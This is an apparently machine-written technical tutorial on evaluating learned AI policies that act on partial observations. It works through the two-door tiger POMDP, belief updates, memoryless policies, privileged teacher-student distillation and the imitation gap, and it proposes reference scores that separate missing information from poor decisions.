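# Evaluating learned AI policies before deployment when they will act on partial observations

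## What a policy sees, what it remembers and what its score measures

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. A learned policy gets this rule from training, usually as a neural network whose parameters an algorithm has adjusted over many episodes until the actions earn a high reward. Learned policies steer robots and cars and recommend medical treatments. Language-model agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, are also learned policies. Before a policy is deployed, its developers run it on test episodes and compute a score, either the average total reward or the share of successful episodes. The decision to deploy depends heavily on this score.

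Nearly all of these policies act on partial observations. A car's cameras do not show the cyclist behind the van, a medical record omits the pills the patient stopped taking, and a coding agent has read only the files it opened. The missing facts can decide the outcome, and the way they are missing may differ between testing and deployment. A policy can therefore score well and then do badly in use, or get a mediocre score even though no policy with the same observations could have done better. To tell these cases apart before deployment, we need a few precise terms and a problem small enough to solve by hand.

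### The two-door listening problem

The standard mathematical model of acting on partial observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for artificial intelligence researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. A POMDP has six parts: the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into state s′, the reward R(s, a), the possible observations, and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The policy receives one observation per step and never receives the state itself. Any part of the state that affects the outcome but does not appear in the observation is a hidden variable.

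Their best-known example puts an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and produces a sound from the left or the right. The sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the original version, the tiger moves at random after each door is opened and the game continues, with later rewards counting for less. In the simpler version used here, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, the game ends when a door opens, and all rewards count in full.

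The tiger's side is the hidden variable and each sound is an observation. The history is the list of everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode, for instance "listen, left, listen, right, listen, left". Memory is whatever the policy carries forward from that history. It might be the whole list, the most recent entries, the internal state of a recurrent network or written notes.

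### Belief, and how much memory is enough

An agent with this history ought to have some opinion about the tiger. The belief makes the opinion exact: it is the probability distribution over the hidden variables given the history. To update it, the agent carries each old possibility forward through the action it has just taken, multiplies the result by how probable the new observation would be in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

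b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and the divisor is the overall probability of the observation. In the two-door problem, listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation term changes the belief. The belief in "left" starts at 0.5. One sound from the left raises it to 0.85, a second to 0.97, and a third to 0.995. If the first sound comes from the left and the second from the right, the belief returns to exactly 0.5.

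The transition term matters once the state can change. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The agent can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other three squares apart, and it starts with a belief of one third in each of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west. After one try it does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After a second try it again does not see the goal, and its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.74, so it has learned where it probably is from two identical observations.

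A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds nothing about the present state and cannot raise the expected reward. The most likely state alone is not enough. The tiger is most likely on the left after either one left sound or three, but opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 on average after one and 9.4 after three.

A policy may need very little memory. Each left sound multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15 and each right sound divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A policy that stores this difference as a single small number loses nothing by discarding the full transcript.

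### The score as an average over histories

The best policy for this problem listens until one side leads by some number m and then opens the opposite door. Write p for the hearing accuracy and q for 1 − p. The belief at a lead of m gives the chance of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = pᵐ ÷ (pᵐ + qᵐ)

The expected number of listens follows from a short argument. Each sound moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by p − q on average. At the end the lead stands at m on the true side with probability P and at m on the false side with probability 1 − P, an average of m(2P − 1). Dividing the distance by the speed gives:

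expected listens = m(2P − 1) ÷ (p − q)

For m = 3 and p = 0.85, P is 0.9945 and the expected number of listens is 4.24. Opening a door earns an average of 10 × 0.9945 − 100 × 0.0055 = 9.40, and listening subtracts 4.24, so the score is 5.16. A lead of two scores 3.99 and a lead of four scores 4.19, so three is best. (Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is optimal in their repeated game, where listening also delays the next prize.) An agent that could see through the doors would score 10. The difference of 4.84 comes from not being able to see through them, so further training cannot remove it.

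In general the score of a policy is

J = Σₕ P(h) V(h)

where h runs over complete histories, P(h) is the probability that an episode produces that history, and V(h) is the average total reward of the episodes that do. V(h) has to be an average because two episodes can look identical to the policy while the tiger sits on different sides. The history "left, left, left, open right" has a probability of 0.31 and a value of 6.40. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, write the score of a decision problem in much the same form, and their notation separates the two things that make a history likely. The world contributes the product of all the chance probabilities along the way. The policy contributes only whether it picks the actions that the history contains. When the world changes and the policy does not, the chance probabilities are what move.

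Because J is a weighted average, a policy can score well and still fail nearly every time after a rare history. Suppose training has left the lead-of-three policy with a fault: in episodes of fifteen or more listens, it opens the wrong door, the one the sounds point to, and meets the tiger 99.5% of the time. The sounds rarely disagree for that long, so only about one episode in 320 gets there. The fault lowers the score from 5.16 to 4.82. In a test of a thousand episodes, the random error of the mean is also about 0.3, so a tester who looks only at the mean has little chance of noticing the fault. Sorting the log by episode length would show it plainly in the three or so longest episodes.

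### Policies that forget

A memoryless policy acts on the latest observation alone. In the two-door problem, that means listening once and opening the door opposite the sound, for a score of 10 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 − 1 = −7.5. Listening again would lose a point without any benefit, because the policy does not retain the earlier sound. Each sound is as accurate as those behind the score of 5.16, so the whole difference of 12.66 comes from failing to combine them.

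Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that a policy without memory can do arbitrarily worse than one that sees the state. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward of R and leads to the second state. In the second, B earns R and leads back to the first. The wrong action loses R and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that sees the state earns R at every step. A memoryless policy that always picks the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step. Tossing a coin at every step averages zero, which beats any fixed choice by an arbitrarily large margin because R can be any size. Alternating A and B does far better than the coin, since it loses R at most once and then earns R at every step.

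To alternate, a policy needs no record of what it has observed, but it must track whether the step is odd or even. This clock is a kind of memory that a tester can easily overlook. A clock also helps in the two-door problem. Suppose the policy opens a door after an odd-numbered listen only if the sound came from the right, and after an even-numbered listen only if it came from the left. It still uses only the last sound and the clock, but reaching the second listen now implies that the first sound came from the left, and the score rises from −7.5 to about −2.6.

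These constructions are worst cases. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2022) examines how typical they are, using 28 standard benchmark problems. It computes the best memoryless policy for each problem over 20 steps, allowing a different rule at each step, and compares its score with an upper bound on what any policy with memory could score. The shortfall from that bound was under 20% in 20 of the 28 problems, and zero to one decimal place in three. It was largest, at 122%, in the repeated tiger problem, where the best memoryless policy had a negative score and the bound was positive. The true shortfalls may be somewhat smaller, since the bound can be higher than any achievable score. The benchmarks are also small, most with fewer than twenty states. Still, the shortfall varies so much between problems that an evaluator has to check, for each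 task, whether a policy needs memory.

The results also apply to policies with limited memory. Müller and Montúfar (2021) point out in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that one can treat such a policy as a memoryless policy in a larger world whose state includes the contents of the memory. For example, a robot that keeps the last four camera frames is memoryless with respect to a four-frame observation. It has no record of what happened five frames ago, just as the first sound was lost in the example above.

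More memory never lowers the best score open to a single decision maker, who can always ignore it, though Berker and colleagues note that this fails in games with two players. They measure the value of information by dividing the best score with it by the best score without it, using the non-negative payoffs that make this ratio largest. For a buyer who must accept or decline a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, the ratio for a perfect inspection is 2, so the inspection can at most double the best score, whatever the buyer's payoffs. A small ratio would reassure an evaluator who does not yet know exactly what users will want from a policy. But the ratio is hard to compute. The problem is NP-complete for perfect information, and harder still for recall unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. The two-door problem has a large negative payoff, so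 differences in points are a better measure there than ratios.

### When the hearing gets worse

The lead-of-three policy does worse in a noisier building, where the sound comes from the correct side only 70% of the time. The policy is unchanged and still waits for a lead of three, but that lead now corresponds to a belief of 0.927 instead of 0.995. The share of episodes that end with the tiger rises from 0.5% to 7.3%, roughly thirteen times as many. The policy also needs more listens, 6.41 on average instead of 4.24, and its score falls to −4.43.

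| Lead before opening | Correct door at 85% | Listens at 85% | Score at 85% | Correct door at 70% | Listens at 70% | Score at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | −7.50 | 70.0% | 1.00 | −24.00 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 | 84.5% | 3.45 | −10.52 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | **5.16** | 92.7% | 6.41 | −4.43 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 | 96.7% | 9.35 | **−2.94** |
| 5 | 100.0% | 7.14 | 2.84 | 98.6% | 12.14 | −3.71 |

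The score falls by 9.6 points, from 5.16 to −4.43. Retraining would recover only 1.5 of them, because the best policy for the noisier building, which waits for a lead of four, scores −2.94. The other 8.1 points were lost because the sounds carry less information, and no policy that receives the same sounds can recover them. A better microphone might, and so might permission to leave both doors shut, which would score 0 and beat every policy in the right-hand column. Someone who saw only the scores of 5.16 in the test and −4.43 in use could not tell which remedy to choose. The reference scores needed to split the loss this way take work to obtain in a problem of realistic size.

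Re-tuning to a larger lead also requires more memory, which the table does not show. For a lead of three, the counter has to distinguish five values, from −2 to 2, before a door opens. For a lead of four, it has to distinguish seven. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same in the repeated game, where lowering the accuracy from 85% to 65% raised the optimal lead from two to five. They concluded that, in general, less reliable observations call for more memory. A policy with just enough memory for the test may therefore have too little in deployment if its observations are less reliable there.

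The policy with the hidden fault described earlier does worse than the average. With poorer hearing, the sounds disagree for longer, and the share of episodes that reach fifteen listens rises from 0.3% to 6.3%. The fault lowered the score by 0.34 points in the test and now lowers it by 5.9, to −10.3. V(h) was already very low for the long histories, but it had little effect on the score until poorer hearing raised their P(h).

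### Why a fixed policy can lose nothing

In principle, a policy that acts on partial observations need not lose anything by being fixed in advance rather than continuing to learn. Its rule for choosing actions stays fixed while its memory changes during the episode, and its actions change with the memory. Kaelbling and colleagues represent such a rule as a policy tree. The top node holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to the next action, so the tree already contains every response the agent will need.

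If such a plan is the best beforehand, it is also the best after every history it reaches. Suppose that after some history h, which the plan reaches with probability P(h), another way of continuing would earn g points more on average. Changing the plan to use that continuation after h alone would raise its score by P(h) × g, so the original plan could not have been the best. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call it a minimal principle of rationality that someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again "unless there is a change in information or in preferences".

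The argument applies to the best plan, which a trained network only approximates. The approximation tends to be worst for rare histories, because they contribute so little to the average during training. Even for the best plan, the argument holds only under three conditions, and checking them is most of an evaluator's work before deployment.

The model must be right, because both P(h) and g come from assumptions about how the world behaves, and the plan is only as good as those assumptions. Waiting for a lead of three was the best plan when hearing was 85% accurate, but it scored 1.5 points below the best plan when hearing was 70% accurate. A learned policy may contain no explicit model, in which case its training episodes serve as the model and the frequency of events in them replaces the probabilities. A designer who was unsure whether the accuracy was 85% or 70% could still have built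 a correct model by making the accuracy a hidden variable. The best fixed policy would then treat frequent disagreement among the sounds as a sign of poor hearing and wait for a larger lead.

Writing a new continuation into the plan "for this history only" assumes that the policy remembers enough to tell h from histories that call for a different continuation. The designer's cautious policy already needs to remember more than the lead, because a lead of three after three sounds and a lead of three after thirteen now indicate different accuracies. When the memory merges such histories, a change made for one also affects the others. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) face this problem in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, because changing a memoryless policy's rule at one step changes both which states produce the observations at later steps and how much earlier actions are worth.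 Their method therefore improves one step at a time and recomputes in between, and it guarantees only a policy that no single-step change can improve. Singh and colleagues show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation. Which policy is best overall then depends on how often each observation occurs, and that can differ between the test and use. With too little memory, even the advice to stick to a good plan becomes contentious. Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver cannot tell two motorway exits apart and, on reaching an exit, finds a reason to abandon the best plan.

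The observations in deployment must be of the same kind as in the test. A policy tree has branches only for the observations its designer listed. If the microphone in use sometimes returns silence, the tree has no branch for it, and if the microphone delivers each sound one step late, the policy follows the wrong branch. A neural network still produces an action, as it does for any input of the right shape, but the test score doesn't measure whether that action is sensible. A history that never occurs in the test has P(h) = 0, so two policies that differ only on such histories have the same J.

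## Compare what the policy sees in training, in the test and in use

An input that was exact in the test may be late or noisy on the real machine, and nothing in the policy's output will show it. An evaluator can find most such differences on paper, using a table with a row for each variable that could change the best action and columns for training, test and use. Each entry records whether the variable is seen, delayed, noisy, occluded or absent. Variables that nobody measures need rows too. In the two-door listening problem, one row is for which door the tiger is behind and another is for how accurate the hearing is, although neither appears in any observation.

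The example below is for an invented but typical four-legged robot that learns to walk in simulation and will work outdoors. Training has two columns because it involves two policies, a teacher and a student.

| Variable | Training: teacher | Training: student | Test in simulation | Use outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | seen | noisy | noisy | noisy |
| Body speed | seen | noisy | seen | noisy |
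| Height of the ground ahead | seen | noisy | noisy | noisy, delayed, sometimes occluded |
| Ground under the feet | seen | occluded | occluded | occluded |
| Forces on the feet | seen | absent | absent | absent |
| Friction | seen | absent | absent | absent |

The test and use columns differ in two rows. The test script gives the policy the simulator's exact body speed, while the real robot has only an estimate that drifts, so the policy has better information in the test than it will have outdoors. The real camera also lags, and tall grass hides the ground from it. Both differences are easy to fix by using the estimated speed in the test and adding lag and hidden patches to the simulated camera.

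Matching entries in the table don't guarantee that the test resembles use. Friction is absent from every column but the teacher's, yet a test on dry concrete is weak evidence of how the policy will perform on ice. A policy with memory can also recover some of what it doesn't currently observe. It can use camera images from a second ago to recover the ground under its feet, and infer friction from a slipping foot. It helps to note beside each missing observation how the policy could recover it from its history, because the differences between teacher and student, the widest in the table, do harm only where the policy can't do this.

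### Teachers that see more than their students

A policy that learns directly from camera images must learn to interpret the images and choose actions at the same time, which is slow. A simulator provides the full state, so developers often first train a teacher by reinforcement learning on privileged information, which is available in training but not in use. They then train a student, which receives only the robot's own observations, to copy the teacher.

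Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of copying. The developers record the teacher's episodes and train the student to predict each action from what the student would have observed at that moment. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the student acts, and the teacher labels every situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The student then retrains on the growing dataset.

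The method became well known through work on legged robots. *RAIWAY* (2026), which describes a two-legged robot on large wheels, recounts some of the history. Lee and colleagues gave their teacher the contact states and forces of the feet in 2020, and Miki and colleagues added the direction of the ground's surface at each contact in 2022. Between those two studies, Kumar and colleagues trained a robot to reconstruct a compressed code of the privileged factors from its recent joint readings. *SOLO* (2026) describes privileged teachers as a standard recipe for legged locomotion. It notes that most of this work widened the range of terrain or improved the teacher, and it focuses instead on students that prove fragile in long, uninterrupted runs.

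These successes fit the table above. Walking provides much of the evidence that the student lacks, since every step tests the ground. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods for language models, gives the general condition that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time.

### What a student learns from a teacher that never listens

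In the two-door problem the student could reconstruct the tiger's position, but only by listening. The teacher sees the tiger, so it opens the prize door at once and scores 10. All of its recorded episodes look alike to the student up to the moment of action, and half of them continue with "open left" and half with "open right". The student learns to open a door at random and scores

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

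The best policy with the same hearing scores 5.16. The student may have enough memory for that policy, but none of the examples it receives includes listening.

DAgger does not help here, because the student opens a door on its first move and the teacher has no new observations to label. If someone forced the student to listen first, the labels would be good. After three sounds from the left, the teacher would open the right-hand door in 99.5% of cases, and the student would learn to do the same. The student could learn from this teacher how to use evidence, but not that it should collect any.

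Copying the teacher can lower the student's score even when the student gets evidence without using a move. Suppose the student hears one sound before its first move. After a sound from the left, the teacher opens the right-hand door in 85% of the examples and the left-hand door in 15%. A student that reproduces these proportions picks the prize door with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, and scores −18.05 on average. Always opening the door more likely to hold the prize would score −6.5 on average.

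Taking the student's most probable action would fix that case, but *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes one it would not fix. In this game there is no option to listen, and the correct door is equally likely to be the left or the right. Opening the correct door pays 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and opening the wrong door pays nothing. The student again learns to choose at random, because the teacher's actions show which door was correct but not how much it paid. Choosing at random earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1.

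### Why more data does not close the imitation gap

The imitation gap is the teacher's score minus the student's. In the two-door problem it is 10 − (−45) = 55 points. Of these, 4.84 are unavoidable because the student can't see through the doors, and the other 50.16 come from copying this particular teacher.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split the student's training loss in a way that shows what more data can and cannot do. They measure the loss by the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. Call the teacher's action probabilities T, the student's p, and the average of T over all the situations that look the same to the student T̄. Then, on average,

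KL(T ‖ p) = KL(T ‖ T̄) + KL(T̄ ‖ p)

The last term is the fitting error, and more examples or a larger network can shrink it towards zero. The term before it, which Dai and colleagues call the observation residual, does not contain the student's policy p, so fitting cannot change it. For the opening move in the two-door problem, the residual is exactly one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. After the student has listened until one side leads by three, the residual is about 0.05 bits. Only a better observation reduces it, and the teacher never demonstrates how to get one.

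Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, checked this explanation with a control experiment on four tasks. Most students that saw less than their teachers did badly. When they repeated the training with students that received the same information as the teachers, every copying method they tried matched or approached the teacher's score, so the networks and training budget were evidently adequate.

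### When copying beats learning directly

The two-door problem is an extreme case, because the student gets no evidence unless it accepts a penalty to get it. Many robots receive observations whatever the policy does, and those observations nearly reveal the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this less extreme setting, comparing copying a privileged expert with reinforcement learning on the observations alone.

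The theoretical model is the perturbed Block MDP. In an ordinary Block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a single observation identifies the state. In the perturbed version, this holds with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, the observation comes from an arbitrary distribution and may look like an observation from another state. For example, a camera that returns one misleading frame in a hundred has a δ of 0.01.

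How well a copied policy does depends on how certain the belief is. Song and colleagues define the decodability error as one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over histories. When this error is small, the student can usually infer which state the expert would have seen and act accordingly. How well a policy learned directly from the last L observations does depends instead on how much the belief would change if everything before that window were discarded. They call this change the belief contraction error and prove that, for δ below 1/8, each added frame multiplies an upper bound on it by √(8δ). At δ = 0.01, each frame makes the bound about 3.5 times smaller.

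This second result holds however randomly the world moves, but the decodability error depends heavily on randomness. If each state and action determine the next state, every observation adds to the earlier ones and the belief sharpens. The copied policy then loses at most an amount of order δ, plus a term

2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

for the limited window, where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. If the state instead reshuffles at random at every step, earlier observations say nothing about the present one. The student faces the full error of the current frame each time. Song and colleagues construct such a case, in which even the closest imitation departs from the expert's behaviour by an amount that grows in proportion to δH, up to a ceiling, however long the window. Direct learning escapes this problem because it looks for the best action given the belief and has no expert to match.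 Its price is computing time, which in their guarantee grows exponentially with the window.

Song and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid from short stacks of images. Without randomness in the motion, DAgger reached the best final score on all three and got there faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning did comparably well only on the walker, which was easier. The researchers then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it at the higher levels. Longer stacks of images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help the policies trained to imitate the expert.

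They also found that the expert trained for the target conditions is not always the best one to copy. For a test with a noise level of 0.2, they trained experts at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some experts trained above 0.2 produced better students than the one trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. An expert trained with imprecise motors tends to act alike in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses those states. The advantage disappeared when the target environment had no randomness.

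Injected motor noise only approximates the randomness of a real machine, and Song and colleagues did not study tasks in which the policy has to seek information. Perfect motors in a simulator can make a copied policy look better than it is, so the test should include realistic motor noise.

Copying a teacher that sees everything can work well when the student can recover the information it lacks. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a student policy for a robot arm that pushes objects aside to free a target. The student had one clear view of the whole scene from before the arm blocked the camera, a recurrent memory, and a predicted course of events from a simulation of that scene. In simulation, the student succeeded in 90.7% of test scenes and the teacher in 96.7%. On a real arm,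 the figures were 90% and 95%, but the student took 67 seconds and the teacher 193, because the arm had to withdraw about 17 times per trial to restore the teacher's view. With the same 26,373 labels, students trained on situations they had got into themselves succeeded in 87.8% of scenes, compared with 66.7% for students trained only on the teacher's episodes. Better data could help because most of the remaining error was fitting error.

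### Teachers that stay within the student's reach

If the teacher's extra knowledge causes the gap, one remedy is to stop the teacher from relying on it. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a four-legged robot that chases people and other robots. A teacher trained on the assumption that both sides play perfectly with full knowledge was a poor supervisor. Students lost less of their teacher's performance when the teacher had trained against random or imperfect opponents.

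Li and colleagues' Guided Policy Optimization trains a guider, which sees the full state, together with a learner, which sees only partial observations. In each round, the guider acts and improves its policy by a small step of reinforcement learning. The learner copies the improved policy, and the guider then returns to the learner's policy before the next round.

The game with prizes of 2 and 1 shows why it matters that the guider returns to the learner's policy after each round. Both policies start by choosing at random. When the left door is correct, the guider's step towards "left" is twice as large as its step towards "right" when the right door is correct, because the prize is twice as large. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it copies the average, a small move to the left. The guider restarts from there, and after many rounds both policies always open the left door. A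 fully trained teacher would always open the correct door, so its actions would not reflect the difference between the prizes.

Li and colleagues prove that, with idealised updates, the learner improves as it would under direct reinforcement learning. The learner also reached the best possible score in their version of the listening problem. On simulated robots with joint speeds removed and noise added, their two main variants generally outperformed all the alternatives. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the robots, and their performance fell quickly as the noise grew. The two variants also did best on most of 15 memory tasks, but they did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on a hard counting task, where the guider advanced beyond what the learner's memory could hold.

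Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher's inputs instead. Their method, RAIL, trains one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's to produce the same code when the observations come from the same state, so the code can contain only information common to both. The teacher learns to act on the code alone, and in use the student's encoder replaces the teacher's. The researchers don't train the encoders on the reward, because that would bring information only the teacher has back into the code. When they did, the student's success rate on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

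The table gives the students' results, as success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for the last.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
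| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

In Corners, the goal is in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which. The cloned student scores 24%, about what it would get by going to a random corner. But it could easily find the goal by visiting the corners in turn, which takes at most 28 of the 60 moves allowed. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees every neighbouring square and never has to turn, while the student sees only the three squares in front of it. The earlier copying methods did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher, which solved both tasks every time.

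SITT penalises the teacher for actions that the student cannot match. This narrowed the gap between them partly by making the teacher worse. In QuarterCheetah, a running task with partly masked images, the teacher's reward fell from 2,187 to 963. COSIL combines the task's reward with a penalty for straying too far from the teacher. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), where they tuned the permitted distance for each task and matched or beat the alternatives. Mammadov and colleagues used one fixed distance throughout, so their result for COSIL may be unfairly low.

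Designers of walking robots have adopted simpler versions of the idea. The teacher in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) chooses its actions only from quantities that the student can infer. Privileged inputs, such as the height of the ground under the feet, go to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only in training. *PROOF* (2026) gives the teacher a map of the terrain but sometimes removes it at random, so the teacher must also learn to walk without one. The student has a depth camera and a recurrent memory.

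### Checks before trusting the score

The student's score is the one that counts, and *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a teacher's score can mislead. The two teachers were planning programs that had to find as many objects of one kind as possible in a simulated home within a fixed number of steps. One knew where every object was, and the other had to search room by room. Each then taught a copy of the same vision-language model, which received only camera images and a countdown. The table gives the percentage of objects found.

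| Steps allowed | 150 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that knows every location | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Its student | 28.3 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 65.5 |
| Teacher that has to search | 45.7 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Its student | 31.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 72.7 |

The better teacher had the worse student at every budget, so choosing between the two systems by their teachers' scores would have picked the wrong one. Each student's figure has a margin of about seven points either way, so only the 13-point difference at 400 steps is clearly larger than the noise. The teachers also differed in how they planned, so missing information may not fully explain why the students' ranking was reversed.

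The test must also withhold every privileged input, which is easy to get wrong when teacher and student share code. In Guided Policy Optimization, one network can serve as both guider and learner. It takes the full state, the partial observation and a marker for its role, and the state is replaced with zeros when it acts as the learner. A test script that leaves the real state in place would score the guider instead. Leaks can also be less visible. Mammadov and colleagues looked for them by training a small network to predict the hidden information from the policy's internal representation. In Corners, it predicted the target corner correctly 25.4% of the time, no better than chance, but recovered the robot's own position every time.

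*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate, before training a student, how much of the teacher's behaviour it could copy. For each recorded situation, the evaluator finds those in which the student's observations would be most similar and calculates how often the teacher takes its most common action among them. The average is a ceiling on how often any student could agree with the teacher. In the two-door problem, it would be 50% at the start and 85% after one sound. Meng and colleagues studied policies that choose which medical tests or other measurements to pay for, and obtained ceilings between 30% and 53% across their datasets. Their students still matched or beat other methods, so a low ceiling means that the student will act differently from its teacher, but not necessarily badly.

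The last check is to search the test log for actions whose only purpose is to gain information. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in Car-Flag, where a car must reach a flag that may be on its left or right and can find out which only by first driving to another flag. A teacher that already knows the side never makes this detour, so an evaluator can count how many of the student's episodes include it. A student can still learn some information-gathering actions from a teacher that already has the information. The pursuing robot of Bajcsy and colleagues learned to turn and look for its target from a teacher that always knew where the target was, probably because a pursuer has to turn towards its target anyway.

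Dai and colleagues ran this kind of count on models that answer questions about images. The teacher received an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, and the student received the whole picture and a zoom tool. The original model used the tool on every question, but students from four published methods used it on only 7% to 59% of them. They also answered "yes" to false claims about the picture 14 to 28 points more often than the original model. When Dai and colleagues forced a student to zoom, it still found the right region, so it could still use the tool but did so less often. Their own method rewards the model for zooming in on the right place and trains it to zoom on questions it tends to get wrong when it answers directly. The smaller of their two models kept 87% of its zoom calls and averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for a student trained only by copying.

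## Choose reference scores that separate missing information from poor decisions

In the two-door listening problem, comparing the student's score with that of the best policy with the same hearing showed how much of the student's shortfall was unavoidable. Most test scores lack such a reference. If an agent that orders stock for a warehouse runs up costs of 8,539 dollars, it may have missed the signs of a blocked port, or it may have noticed them and ordered badly. The total doesn't show which happened, but better sensors or paid inspections help with the first fault, and better training or planning helps with the second.

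### What an all-seeing reference mixes together

Benchmarks often compare a policy with one that sees everything. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The richest model finished with a net worth of 24,351, and the reference rule with 131,510. But the rule reads each supplier's true quality and the true effect of each news story, while the models have to infer these from returns, reviews and headlines. The difference of 107,159 therefore includes both the value of that information and the cost of any bad orders. The richest model consulted every required kind of evidence before 97% of its orders and price changes, but that doesn't show how much more it could have earned from the same evidence. The rule is also not optimal, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference is not an upper limit on the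 possible improvement.

A fair reference policy, which receives exactly the observations that the tested policy receives, divides the shortfall in two:

all-seeing score − policy's score = (all-seeing score − fair score) + (fair score − policy's score)

The difference between the all-seeing and fair scores is the performance lost to missing information, which no change to the policy can recover. The difference between the fair score and the policy's score is the performance lost because the policy uses the available information badly. This second loss can come from bad inferences or bad actions, and telling them apart requires further evidence about what the policy inferred.

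Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, apply the same split to single decisions. They had a language model move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, and estimated its beliefs and preferences from its internal activations and its choices. When the model reasoned before acting, its average loss relative to a choice made with full information fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. The loss from acting against its own estimated belief fell from 0.47 to 0.27, but the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The total alone would therefore understate the improvement in the model's decisions. The rise in loss from uncertainty may come partly from the estimation method, which located the model in the grid less accurately after it had reasoned. The model could see the whole grid, so none of the uncertainty came from information hidden by the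 environment.

### Four references and how to compute them

| Reference | Information it uses | How to compute it | What can prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-blind rule | Routine facts such as current stock, but no signals about hidden variables | Tune a simple fixed rule | Very little |
| Best memoryless policy | The latest observation | Search all the rules in a small problem, or train a network without memory in a large one | Training may not find the best one |
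| Fair reference policy | Everything the tested policy receives, including its history | Update the belief at each step and plan from it | No reliable model of the environment, or too many hidden states |
| All-seeing reference | The full state | Plan or train in a simulator that exposes the state | No simulator or record contains the state |

In the two-door problem, these references score −45, −7.5, 5.16 and 10.

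The floor should be the score of the best possible signal-blind rule, because a weak floor makes policies look more skilled than they are. Even a crude signal-blind rule is a useful comparison. The supermarket in the study by Zhang and colleagues starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so an owner who did nothing could pay the rent for 50 days. Four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days.

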